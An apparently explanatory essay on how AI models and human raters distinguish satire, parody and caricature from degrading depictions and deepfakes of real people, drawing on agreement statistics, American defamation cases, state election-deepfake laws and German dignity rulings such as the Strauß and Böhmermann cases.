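# Can AI models reliably tell satire and caricature from degrading depictions of real people?

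## What has to be told apart, and how agreement is measured

Satire uses ridicule, irony or exaggeration to criticise a person, an institution or a practice. Editors, publishers and courts have long had to decide how much ridicule a person must put up with. AI models now help social media companies decide whether a mocking picture, video or text about a real person stays online, and they also produce or refuse such material when users ask for it.

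Satire overlaps with several neighbouring categories, and the researchers who build tests for models draw the lines between them in different places.

### The terms

Parody imitates a recognisable work, style or voice for comic or critical effect, whereas satire need not imitate anything. In its 2014 *Deckmyn* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humour or mockery, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law.

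A caricature is a likeness of a real person that exaggerates features or conduct. Since 1982 there has been a method for drawing caricatures of faces that a computer can follow. It subtracts the average face from the subject's face, multiplies the difference by a number larger than one, and adds the result back to the average, so large ears become even larger. This exaggeration doesn't require malice, and caricatures can be affectionate.

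A degrading depiction demeans or humiliates a real person. Plenty of satire does this on purpose, so the correct label for some pictures is both "satire" and "degrading".

A deepfake is realistic synthetic or altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate material made with face-swapping software, and it still carries that association. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) collected 826 peer-reviewed papers for *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* and found a stated or implied definition in 659 of them. Of those 659, 94.7% covered deceptive uses and 16.7% covered non-deceptive ones, with some covering both. A definition that leaves out intent is more useful, because a realistic video can also be a joke.

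European law also leaves out intent. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in Zolynski's *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (2026), covers AI-made or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission (2026) gives satirical deepfakes a separate heading in its guidelines on the Act. According to *EU AI Act update*, a summary of those guidelines by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, a lighter labelling rule applies to deepfakes that form part of an evidently satirical work, though the Commission reads that category strictly. So a video can be both a deepfake and satire, in law as well as in ordinary speech.

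### Three questions, four test depictions

People who argue about a mocking depiction usually disagree about whether the maker meant it as mockery, whether anyone will take it as fact, and whether it wrongs the person depicted.

Each question needs its own evidence. The caption, the account that posted the depiction and the apparent target are evidence of what the maker meant. Whether people believe the depiction depends on the audience, which is why American courts consider what a hypothetical "reasonable reader" would understand. Whether it wrongs someone depends on what people are owed, so evidence about the maker or the audience can only partly answer that question.

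Four invented depictions make the differences easier to see:

- **A** is a crude cartoon of a head of government as an animal.
- **B** is a realistic, unlabelled video of a minister saying something absurd.
- **C** is the same kind of video, but about a private volunteer at a local charity.
- **D** is a sexualised image of a politician, with a caption presenting it as protest.

| | Did the maker mean mockery? | Will anyone take it as fact? | Does it wrong the person? |
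|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plainly | No | Disputed; many would call it ordinary politics |
| B | Probably | Some viewers will | Perhaps, if viewers believe it |
| C | Unclear; it has no obvious public target | Quite likely, since few viewers know the volunteer | Probably |
| D | The caption suggests so | Depends on how realistic it is | Many would say yes, even if nobody believes it |

These are first impressions, and the law and the platforms will disagree with some of them. But B shows that the answer can be yes to all three for the same clip. Suppose the maker intends a joke about the minister's incompetence, a stranger reposts the clip without context, and half the country believes it. The clip is still satire, but it has also deceived people and damaged someone's reputation. Neither A nor D has to fool anyone, yet far more people would say that D wrongs its subject. C differs from B only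 in showing a volunteer, who is not a public figure, instead of a minister, who is. A public figure is someone whose office or fame exposes them to more criticism and gives them less protection from it.

Research datasets often merge these questions. *WISE* (2025), a paper on detecting fake and satirical news, describes satire as "a form of deceptive news", but adds that it does not aim to mislead maliciously. This definition makes deception part of satire, but A deceives nobody.

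Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had six language models label nearly 100,000 posts from X about the 2024 US election for five kinds of "harmful content", one of which is satire. They acknowledge that the law often protects satire, and they let a post carry several labels, which helps. Still, 60% of the posts received at least one label, and a post could be counted just for being satire. Their definition of hate speech also includes libel (false statements that damage a reputation), which need not involve anyone's identity group.

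The trouble is worse when a depiction can have only one label. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) used a model that reads images and text together to put each AI-generated picture into one of seven categories. These include "defamatory" for mocking or attacking individuals or groups, "benign" for satirical political content, and "fabricated" for images that imitate real or news photographs. A is both mocking and satirical, so it fits the first two, and a still from B could go into any of the three. The published share of "defamatory" images therefore depends on which label the model gave to pictures that fit several.

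Finer labels do not necessarily help. *ViMU* (2026), which tests how well models grasp non-literal meaning in videos, has separate labels for sarcasm, mockery, parody and deadpan. All of these describe how the maker means the video. The deadpan label, for absurd content in a deliberately matter-of-fact style, fits B very well, but a deadpan manner might also lead a viewer to believe B.

### How much AI political imagery tries to deceive

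People who make political imagery for a living describe a broader range of material than videos like B, the focus of much of the alarm about AI and politics. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track manipulation; those in India also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers. The people working against manipulation had expected AI to produce mainly deceptive attacks on candidates, but they saw relatively few.

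The team sorted depictions of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal was promotional or derogatory:

| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes": the Indian prime minister's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes": a candidate's speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's permission |
| Derogatory | "Deep roasts": two opposition leaders face-swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfakes": a speech altered to include controversial statements |

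Soft fakes are humorous or flattering, and viewers don't need to believe them. One Indian consultant said his team deliberately made an image more cartoonish so that viewers would know it was artificial, and that the message still got across. Indian creators also told the researchers that they made fakes obvious partly to lower their legal and reputational risk.

Daepp and colleagues use "deepfake" for only one cell of their table, a narrower use than the definition above. Interviews cannot show how common each type is, and the few available counts are all imperfect. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, classified 70 items from the 2024 US presidential election. They judged 78.3% of the items unrealistic (43.5% flattered their subject and 34.8% attacked it) and classed 11.6% as realistic attacks. The sample is small and comes from an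 incident database, which includes only items that someone thought worth recording.

The Canadian study is much larger, with 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Livernoche and colleagues ran a detector over the images and flagged 5.9% as AI-generated. They call all of these deepfakes, including simple logo edits. Benign and non-political images made up 49.4% of the flagged set, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic images in the "fabricated" category were less common but drew more views than the openly hostile ones. For the United States, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 12% of images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 election were AI-generated. It also notes the complaint that reporting on AI in elections focuses on deepfakes and neglects routine uses.

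Pawelec and Łabuz, writing in 2026 in the *International Journal of Politics, Culture and Society*, argue that nothing justifies calling such material "soft". They say that promotional fakes, such as endorsements from dead people, can also manipulate and deceive, and that a gentle name could make the public and politicians indifferent to them. This is a fair objection to the name, but much AI political imagery is still not meant to pass as real, and a model that treats every synthetic depiction of a politician as an attempted deception will be wrong about most of that material.

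These schemes have a gap that matters for D. An obviously artificial sexualised image of a politician is derogatory and openly fake, so the two axes alone would place it beside the Bollywood skit. Daepp and colleagues discuss sexual deepfakes as a separate problem that spread widely in both countries, but the table doesn't separate such an image from the skit. Its axes cover concealment and favourability, not whether the image wrongs the politician.

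### Two jobs and two errors

A model that judges posts has the finished item, often with a caption and sometimes with the account's history. A model that decides whether to produce a depiction on request has only the request and the surrounding conversation, which can't establish where the picture will end up. The requester may promise to label it as parody and then post it without the label.

Both jobs can go wrong in the same two ways. *Wrongful removal* means taking down or refusing a depiction that the chosen standard allows, and *wrongful retention* means leaving up or producing one that it forbids. The standard is the authority that supplies the right answers: a court, a written policy, a panel of raters, or the person depicted. The same cartoon can lead to either error depending on the standard. Removing A is an error if a platform's policy permits insults to politicians, but leaving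 it up is an error if the policy bans comparing people to animals.

A score has to cover both errors, because either is easy to eliminate alone. A generator that refuses every request involving a real person will have no wrongful retentions, but it will be useless to cartoonists. The consequences also differ between moderation and generation. A removed post loses its audience on that platform, whereas a refused user may go elsewhere. Technologists told Daepp and colleagues that they got round the restrictions on commercial generators by running open models on their own machines. Refusals therefore restrict casual users more than skilled ones.

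### Agreement, and agreement about what

To count errors, an evaluator needs reference labels, the answers that count as correct. These usually come from people, who can differ in their judgments, so the first check is reliability, the extent to which the judges agree with one another.

The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two reviewers give the same answer, but this flatters them. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, explains that the percentage ignores agreement by chance, which is a serious flaw when one answer is much more common than the other. The usual correction for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa:

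$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Expected agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two reviewers look at 100 posts. They agree on 80, and each calls 80% of the posts satire. At random, both would say "satire" 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time and both would say "not satire" 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 0.68, and

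$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.12}{0.32} = 0.375$$

The 80% agreement gives only a modest kappa because the reviewers agreed much less often about which posts were not satire. They must both have said "satire" on 70 posts and "not satire" on 10, and split on the other 20. So of the 20 posts that the first reviewer called "not satire", the second agreed on only 10. If each reviewer had called 50% of the posts satire, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

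Rare categories make the effect stronger. If two reviewers each flag 5 posts in 100 as degrading, with 2 flags in common, they agree on 94 posts (92 that both pass and 2 that both flag), yet kappa is about 0.37. A moderation team could truthfully report 94% agreement even though its members mostly flagged different posts. Researchers also haven't settled what kappa is good enough. They label ranges of values with words such as "fair" and "substantial", but, as James notes, the thresholds are not universally accepted.

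Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to items that some raters skipped, and to graded scales, where a small difference between ratings counts as less disagreement than a large one. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Neither number measures validity, which is whether the judges are assessing the right thing, and high reliability can hide a lack of it. If a guideline required reviewers to mark an image as satire whenever its caption mentioned protest, everyone would label D the same way and kappa would be close to 1, but the label would not show whether the image wrongs the politician. James makes the general point that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, while low agreement can reflect real ambiguity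 in the material.

The same caution applies when the judges are models. Wang and colleagues report a mean alpha of 0.70 for their best combinations of language models, against 0.62 for their best sets of human raters, averaged over all five categories. The models applied the scheme more consistently, but the scheme counts satire as a kind of harm, and a higher alpha doesn't correct that.

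## American law asks whether a reasonable reader would take it as fact

Courts are one possible source of reference labels, and American judges have written a great deal about how they decide cases over satire. People who sue over satire in the United States usually sue for defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation (called libel when it is printed). Judges ask whether a reasonable reader could take the piece as a factual claim about the person, and if the answer is no, the case is usually over. They mostly avoid deciding whether the piece is good satire or too cruel.

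### The test, step by step

The steps come mainly from two decisions, the US Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) and the Texas Supreme Court's *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (2004).

1. The court works out what the publication claims about the person. This is the meaning a reasonable reader would take from it, which can differ from the literal words.
2. The court reads the publication as a whole and in context. The headline, the pictures, the kind of outlet and the news of the day all count.
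3. The court asks whether a reasonable reader could understand the publication, read that way, as stating actual facts about the person. If not, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects it. A judge looks at this first, and a jury settles the meaning if it is ambiguous.
4. If the publication does state facts, the court asks whether they are false. On matters of public concern, a person who sues a media company has to prove that they are.
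5. The court asks how far the publisher was at fault. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", and a private person can win with less.

"Actual malice" means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it doesn't require spite. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials suing for defamation to prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, and it extended the rule to other public figures three years later. The Court has said it treats private people differently because they have less access to the media to answer a falsehood and haven't chosen a life that invites attack.

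The question in step 3 goes back to a 1982 case about a *Penthouse* story in which a fictional Miss Wyoming performed sexual acts at the Miss America pageant. The real Miss Wyoming sued, and the jury agreed that the story was about her. She still lost on appeal because the story described something physically impossible. According to the Supreme Court of Texas, the appeal judges considered whether anyone could reasonably read the story as describing real events, not whether the magazine had called it fiction or humour.

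### A parody meant to wound

The leading case on cruel satire is the US Supreme Court's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In November 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a parody of a series of Campari advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking the liqueur. The parody was a fake interview in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, described his first time as a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. *Hustler* printed "ad parody - not to be taken seriously" in small type at the bottom of the page and listed the page as fiction in the table of contents.

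Falwell sued for invasion of privacy, libel and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial judge dismissed the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the parody as describing actual facts about him, but it awarded him $100,000 plus punitive damages for distress. The evidence of intent included testimony from the publisher, Larry Flynt, that he had wanted to "assassinate" Falwell's integrity. An appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that it depended on whether the publication was outrageous enough, not on whether anyone believed it.

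All eight participating Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that the law normally gives little protection to people who intend to cause emotional distress. But he reasoned that in debate about public affairs, a rule based on bad motives would expose political cartoonists to damages, since their cartoons often exploit a politician's physical traits or embarrassments and are often meant to hurt. So a public figure who sues for emotional distress over a publication like this one must also show that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The jury had already found that the parody stated no facts, so Falwell's claim failed.

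Falwell's lawyers had argued that the parody was so outrageous that it had little in common with ordinary political cartoons. Rehnquist called it "at best a distant cousin" of them and conceded that public debate would lose little if a principled standard could separate the two. But he doubted that such a standard existed, and he was sure that "outrageous" wasn't one, because jurors would apply it according to their own tastes and politics. The Court therefore declined to draw a line between satire and degradation. For public figures, a model trained to follow American defamation law would need to recognise factual claims rather than draw that line.

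### A joke can still contain a factual claim

After a brawl at a high school wrestling match in Ohio, the state athletic association suspended the team Mike Milkovich coached, but a court overturned the suspension. A sports columnist then wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied under oath. The Ohio courts treated the column as protected opinion, partly because it ran on the sports page, where readers expect insults and exaggeration.

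The US Supreme Court disagreed and refused to create a separate protection for opinion. "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", because both imply that the speaker knows something about Jones. The majority thought the column implied that Milkovich had committed perjury, an accusation someone could check by comparing his two sets of testimony. Exaggerated and figurative language remained protected, as did statements that nobody could prove false.

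Mockery therefore does not excuse a checkable accusation inside a piece of satire. A cartoon of a mayor as a pig is safe, but one that shows the pig taking a bribe from a named builder might not be if readers would take the bribe as a real allegation.

Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, agreed with the majority on nearly all of the law but dissented because he read the same column differently. He pointed to words such as "apparently" and "probably", and noted that the columnist had plainly not attended the court hearing. Brennan thought any reasonable reader would see that the columnist was guessing.

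*Milkovich* may also have changed less than lawyers expected. In 2016, Niehoff and Messenger observed that media lawyers simply replaced "opinion" with "rhetorical hyperbole" in their briefs, as quoted in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co*. Most courts then probably reached the results they would have reached anyway. If that is right, outcomes depend less on the exact wording of the test than on the judges' own sense of how people read.

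### Real readers believed it, and the satire was still lawful

In 1999 a court in Texas sent a thirteen-year-old, Christopher Beamon, to juvenile detention for five days over a violent Halloween story he had written for school. The *Dallas Observer*, an alternative weekly, responded with a fake news article in which the same officials jailed a six-year-old for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The article invented quotations from the real judge, Darlene Whitten, and the real district attorney, Bruce Isaacks. It ran in the "News" section with no label marking it as satire, and both officials sued.

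Some readers believed the story. The RCFP, a press-freedom organisation, reports that a radio host and a university newspaper also treated it as real. The trial judge thought a jury should decide how a reasonable reader would understand it. The Texas Court of Appeals agreed that a reasonable person could take it as fact.

The Supreme Court of Texas threw the case out. Despite the evidence of confusion, the court said that satire will always mislead some actual readers, and that the test concerns a hypothetical reader who is careful and reads to the end. That reader would notice that, in the story, the girl's disciplinary record included sitting on her feet, prosecutors had considered trying her as an adult, and a religious group had the acronym GOOF. The reader would also know about the Beamon affair and the paper's habit of mocking people. The judges collected examples of people who had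 missed far broader jokes in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. In one case, a Beijing newspaper reported as news that Congress was threatening to leave Washington unless it got a new Capitol with a retractable roof.

Whitten and Isaacks also argued that satirists always act with actual malice because they know their stories are false. Taken literally, that would make *Hustler* liable too, since its editors knew that the interview was fiction. For satire, the court therefore asked whether the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded, that readers could reasonably interpret the piece as stating actual facts. Wanting to ridicule someone is not enough to show actual malice. The *Observer*'s staff testified that they had made the girl six because a child that young can't be detained, and they had corrected readers who wrote in. The appeals court had counted some of the same conduct against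 the paper, including a late "satire" heading on the online version. The RCFP reported that the US Supreme Court declined to review the case, which left the Texas ruling in place without endorsing it.

### Copyright uses "parody" differently

Copyright law uses the word "parody" differently. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), which concerned the rap group 2 Live Crew's reworking of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use, meaning lawful copying without permission. The Court reasoned that a parody has to borrow from the work it comments on, whereas satire about something else can often do without the borrowing and so needs more justification for it. A song that uses Orbison's tune to mock a senator therefore has a weaker copyright defence than one that mocks Orbison's song. This distinction hardly matters in defamation law, where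 the senator would lose whether the song was parody or satire if nobody would take the lyrics as fact. A dataset that takes its "parody" labels from copyright cases would teach a model very little about defamation.

### Does a parody have to admit that it is one?

*Hustler* and the *Observer* both won their cases, though only *Hustler* printed a disclaimer. The Supreme Court of Texas treats a disclaimer as one clue among many that helps the reader, but neither its presence nor its absence decides the case.

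In 2016 Anthony Novak, of Parma, Ohio, made a Facebook page that copied the look of the local police department's page. One post was a job advert that strongly discouraged minorities from applying. The police arrested him under a law against using a computer to disrupt police work. He spent four days in jail, and a jury acquitted him. He then sued the city and the officers in *Novak v. City of Parma*. In 2019, at an early stage of the case, a federal appeals court agreed with him that a parody doesn't have to label itself, since doing so would spoil the joke. The court also said that the law doesn't judge a parody by how the most gullible person on Facebook would read it.

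Novak lost in 2022, when the same court granted the officers immunity. He had deleted comments saying the page was fake and had reposted, word for word, the department's own warning about the impostor. The judges thought the officers could reasonably have believed these acts were unprotected. *The Onion* then filed a brief, itself partly a parody, urging the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that parody works by briefly fooling readers, who then see the joke and understand the criticism better for having fallen for it, and that a disclaimer at the top prevents this. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so it did not rule on that argument.

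The argument is persuasive for text, because a reader who keeps going will soon reach something absurd. Novak's deletions show its limit, since he removed clues that other people had supplied. The argument also works less well for short videos, which may contain nothing beyond the part that fools people.

### What realistic video does to the test

A drawing is visibly invented, but in a realistic video the reasonable viewer has to find the joke in the words, the situation or the surroundings. This is harder than what the Texas court expected of newspaper readers. A ten-second clip has no later paragraphs to supply clues like GOOF. *Observer* readers also had the newspaper itself in front of them, whereas a clip can reach people through strangers' accounts, without its original title.

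Christopher Kohls's video of Kamala Harris shows both problems. In July 2024 Kohls posted a fake campaign advert in which a synthetic version of Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". He put "PARODY" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video the same day without that word, and his post drew more than 100 million views. The lines are a strong clue, since candidates don't talk this way in their own adverts. But the voice doesn't help viewers notice this, and the context they got depended on who shared the video.

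Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, considers the fear of deepfakes fooling people largely overhyped, and says that people have rightly called out most AI-modified content. That fits the evidence that much political AI imagery is openly fake. The argument is weaker for the realistic minority, because if someone has to call out a clip, that suggests the clip wasn't clearly fake on its own. Reasonable viewers may also become more sceptical as synthetic video gets more common. If courts took that into account, they could treat a clip as a factual claim one year and the same clip as an obvious joke a few years later.

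### Rulings on election deepfakes

Several states have passed laws to address such videos instead of leaving them to defamation suits. New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey have laws on candidate impersonation or altered political media, according to *Is This Real?* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. Satirists who have challenged laws like these in court have mostly won.

California passed AB 2839 in response to Kohls's video. The law covered digitally altered election content that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". This standard resembles the defamation test, but the law did not require actual damage to anyone's reputation. The content only had to be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Any recipient could sue. Satire was exempt if it carried a label in text no smaller than the largest other text on screen.

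In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law. He called online videos and posts today's political cartoons and said that legislators cannot override the tradition of parody and satire, even if their fear of manipulated media is justified. He added that defamation and privacy law already offered remedies, and that people could answer a misleading video with more speech. He left room for a narrower labelling rule but found that the required label would fill the whole screen in Kohls's case and drown out the joke. He struck the law down in August 2025.

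Kohls did worse in Minnesota, where the law covers only deepfakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. In January 2025 a federal judge there denied his request to block the law, reasoning that it probably didn't cover his videos because he labels them as parody. His label had been too small to meet California's requirements.

Hawaii's Act 191 also required satire to carry a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and the humorist Dawn O'Brien challenged the law, arguing much as *The Onion* had that mandatory disclaimers make satire ineffective. They won, according to Standing for Freedom, an advocacy site that welcomed the decision.

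On paper, Montana's law protected satire more than Hawaii's did, because it exempted "satire or parody" altogether. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, had sent voters altered images of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that one of the politicians complained that the mailer was meant to injure her reputation or deceive voters. In August 2026 the state's regulator, Christopher Gallus, dismissed the complaints because he judged the mailers "humorous or outlandish" enough to be satire. That reading is debatable, since politicians do hold flags and a voter who didn't know the politician could easily have believed the picture.

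The dismissal came a day before a hearing on whether to block the law. Bartel's lawyers at HLLI, a public-interest law firm, suspected that the state was trying to avoid a ruling, but on 16 September Judge Susan Watters held that the law probably violates the First Amendment. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) quotes the disputed wording, which covers AI content made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". Flynt injured Falwell's reputation on purpose, and *Falwell* protects doing so when nobody would take the result as fact.

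The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that Watters found their fear of enforcement reasonable because of the earlier complaints and Gallus's actions. An exemption for satire is less reassuring when satirists have to wait for an official to agree that it applies.

These cases have limited use as a source of reference labels. The California judge ruled on the statute and did not have to decide whether a reasonable viewer would believe the Harris video. In Montana, the label "satire" came from a regulator facing a lawsuit.

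### A federal judge portrayed as a Nazi

Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, has been working on the judiciary's policies for fake audio and video. In 2026 he revealed that he had been deepfaked himself. Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* describes an AI video on social media that shows him as a maniacal Nazi who recently sentenced a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican".

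The Nazi part is easy under American law because a reasonable viewer would take it as vicious abuse, not as a claim that Furman belongs to the Nazi party. The reason given for the prison sentence is harder. It could be an exaggerated way of calling the judge biased, which is protected, or an accusation that he jailed a man for his politics, which would be serious misconduct. As in *Milkovich*, the accusation could be checked against evidence, here the charges and what the judge said at sentencing, although a motive is harder to disprove than a contradiction between two statements.

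Whether viewers take the line as fact depends largely on what they already know. Someone who had followed the prosecution would recognise it as a partisan jibe, but someone hearing about the sentence for the first time might reject the Nazi imagery and still believe that politics influenced the sentence. A court would probably protect the video, because the cartoonish villain makes everything around him seem exaggerated and because Furman, as a public official, would have to prove actual malice, but two careful people could still label the video differently.

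### The reasonable reader as a measuring standard

An evaluator can't use a survey to determine what a reasonable reader would think. The Supreme Court of Texas quotes a California decision that rules out "taking a poll". Even if 40% of raters believed the *Observer* article, the legal label would still be "not a statement of fact". Surveys of people who misread satire therefore don't measure the legal standard, and a model could predict their results perfectly and still misapply the law.

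Judges also disagree about what a reasonable reader would believe. In *Isaacks*, two courts thought a reasonable reader might believe the article, and a third thought none could. In *Milkovich*, the justices split seven to two over a newspaper column. These cases can't show how often judges disagree, because disputes that reach a high court are unusually close. But they do show that judges who agree on the test can still reach different answers.

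Much of the disagreement is about how much the reader knows and how hard they try. The Texas judges imagined someone who had followed the Beamon affair, knew the paper and finished the article. The Ohio judges gave weight to the column's place on the sports page, while the US Supreme Court found nothing in its general tone to soften the accusation. Courts also assume different levels of ability. In a 1970 case about the word "blackmail" in a newspaper, the Supreme Court said that even "the most careless reader" would have recognised the exaggeration, while the Texas court's reader is "no dullard". The careless reader might take a deadpan joke as fact, though both would recognise an obvious one.

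There is still a good case for the reasonable-reader test. If courts went by whether people were actually fooled, the most gullible part of the audience would set the limits of satire, and dry irony would be riskier than slapstick. A test based on offence would let jurors punish whichever politics they disliked. The reasonable-reader test avoids both problems because it relies on evidence that other people can inspect, such as the headline, the outlet and the absurd details. Evaluators could use the same kind of evidence by specifying what the viewer has seen and knows, asking reviewers to list the clues, and recording the label as holding for that context only. The same Harris video would then be two test items, one with Kohls's title and one without it.

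A moderation model could plausibly follow the test through step 3. It would often lack the evidence for the later steps, because a post rarely shows whether its claims are true and almost never shows what its maker knew. A correct answer at step 3 therefore does not predict who would win in court.

### What the test says of the four depictions

| | Could a reasonable viewer take it as fact? | Fault the person must prove | Likely result in a defamation suit |
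|---|---|---|---|
| A, politician as animal | No | The court never gets that far | Protected |
| B, realistic video of a minister | Depends on the words and the context | Actual malice | Uncertain, leaning towards protected |
| C, the same kind of video of a volunteer | Quite possibly | Some fault, often carelessness | The volunteer has a real chance |
| D, sexualised protest image | Not if it is plainly artificial | Actual malice, if it states a fact | Protected if plainly artificial |

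The US Supreme Court mentioned an early cartoon portraying George Washington as an ass as part of the tradition it was protecting.

The outcome in B depends on how absurd the minister's words are. If the minister announces a plan to tax the moon, the clip is safe even without a label. If he confuses two neighbouring countries, many sensible viewers would believe it, and the clip might damage his reputation. He would still have to show that the maker knew people could reasonably take it as real, or recklessly ignored that possibility. It would help his case if the maker deleted comments that exposed the fake, but leaving off the label doesn't prove knowledge or recklessness.

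In C the same absurdity protects the maker less. Viewers don't know how the volunteer normally talks, there is no public controversy for the clip to comment on, and she doesn't have to prove actual malice. She would still have to show that the clip made a false and damaging claim about her. If it only made her look silly, she might have no defamation claim. A claim for emotional distress might be more likely to succeed, because *Falwell*'s limit on those claims concerned public figures.

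The law would treat D like *Hustler*'s parody. If the image is plainly artificial, it isn't a factual claim about the politician, so claims for defamation and emotional distress both fail, however humiliating the picture is. The caption about protest makes almost no difference, because these claims would fail without it too. A realistic version could amount to a false claim that the politician posed for it or took part in a sexual act, and separate statutes on sexual deepfakes may apply whether or not anyone is fooled.

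## Laws that ask about dignity or consent

In many legal systems, a person can win a case over a picture even if it fooled nobody. German judges consider whether the picture attacks the person's dignity, and under newer statutes on sexual images, the outcome depends on whether the person agreed to the image. These rules matter a great deal for D but little for A.

### The Strauß caricature

In the early 1980s a German satirical magazine printed cartoons of Franz Josef Strauß, the premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with another pig that wore a judge's robe. The criminal courts treated the cartoons as an insult, an offence in Germany, and in June 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint against the conviction. *The Treatment of Hate Speech in German Constitutional Law* presents the case as an example of criticism that violates human dignity. German judges still use the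 four-step method applied in this case.

1. The court decides whether the work is art, without grading it as good or bad. The German constitution contains no clause that lets ordinary laws limit art, so only another constitutional value can outweigh it.
2. The court strips off the satirical "dressing" to find the core message. Here that was roughly that Strauß exploited a compliant judiciary and enjoyed doing so.
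3. The court checks the core and the dressing separately for contempt towards the person. It judges the dressing more leniently, because satire distorts by nature.
4. The court asks whether the work attacks the person's human dignity. Judges normally weigh a person's reputation against free expression, but the constitution makes dignity inviolable, so once they find an attack on it there is nothing left to weigh.

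In 1987, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against cartoons that showed the politician Franz Josef Strauß as a rutting animal. The Court accepted that a politician has to put up with the accusation that he exploits judges, but objected to the sexual imagery used to make it. It reasoned that sexual behaviour belongs to the protected core of a person's private life, and that the imagery was meant to strip Strauß of his dignity. It did not matter whether anyone believed the depiction. Less than a year later, in *Falwell*, the US Supreme Court protected a parody about incest.

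The separation in step 2 is less clean than it sounds, because the cartoonist used the copulation to say that Strauß was improperly close to the judges. Without it, the cartoon would be different and much duller. A court that calls the sex "dressing" has already partly decided that the cartoonist could have left it out.

When an expression does not violate human dignity, German law is more permissive than the Strauß case suggests. *Der Ton macht die Strafbarkeit* (2026), a case note, discusses a Constitutional Court ruling of December 2025 about someone who had likened the pandemic rules and a headmaster to a fascist system and its henchmen. It concludes from the ruling that the constitution generally protects even insulting statements, and that a statement's meaning depends on its occasion and context as well as its wording.

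### A poem judged line by line

In March 2016 the German comedian Jan Böhmermann read a poem about the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, on his television show. Turkey had just summoned the German ambassador over a satirical song on another programme. Böhmermann said he would show Erdoğan the difference between lawful satire and *Schmähkritik*, the legal term for abuse meant only to degrade. He gave the poem that title, and he and his sidekick kept interrupting the reading to say that this was not allowed.

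Erdoğan sued to have the whole poem banned. In *Persönlichkeitsrechtsverletzung* (2017), Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg) barred 18 of its 24 lines. The judges accepted that viewers would recognise the barred lines as absurd inventions, a finding that would have ended an American defamation case. But they said the target of an insult doesn't have to tolerate it just because it obviously isn't serious.

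| What the lines say of Erdoğan | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| He is stupid, cowardly and uptight | Allowed | Exaggerated criticism of how he treats critics and minorities |
| He hits girls while wearing rubber masks | Allowed | Recalls helmeted police beating demonstrators, some of them women |
| He oppresses minorities, kicks Kurds and beats Christians | Allowed | Refers to persecution that neither side disputed |
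| His genitals smell worse than a pig's fart | Barred | Sexual abuse; the pig is especially hurtful to a Muslim |
| He has sex with animals and watches child pornography | Barred | Attributes repulsive sexual conduct to him and plays on prejudices about Turks |

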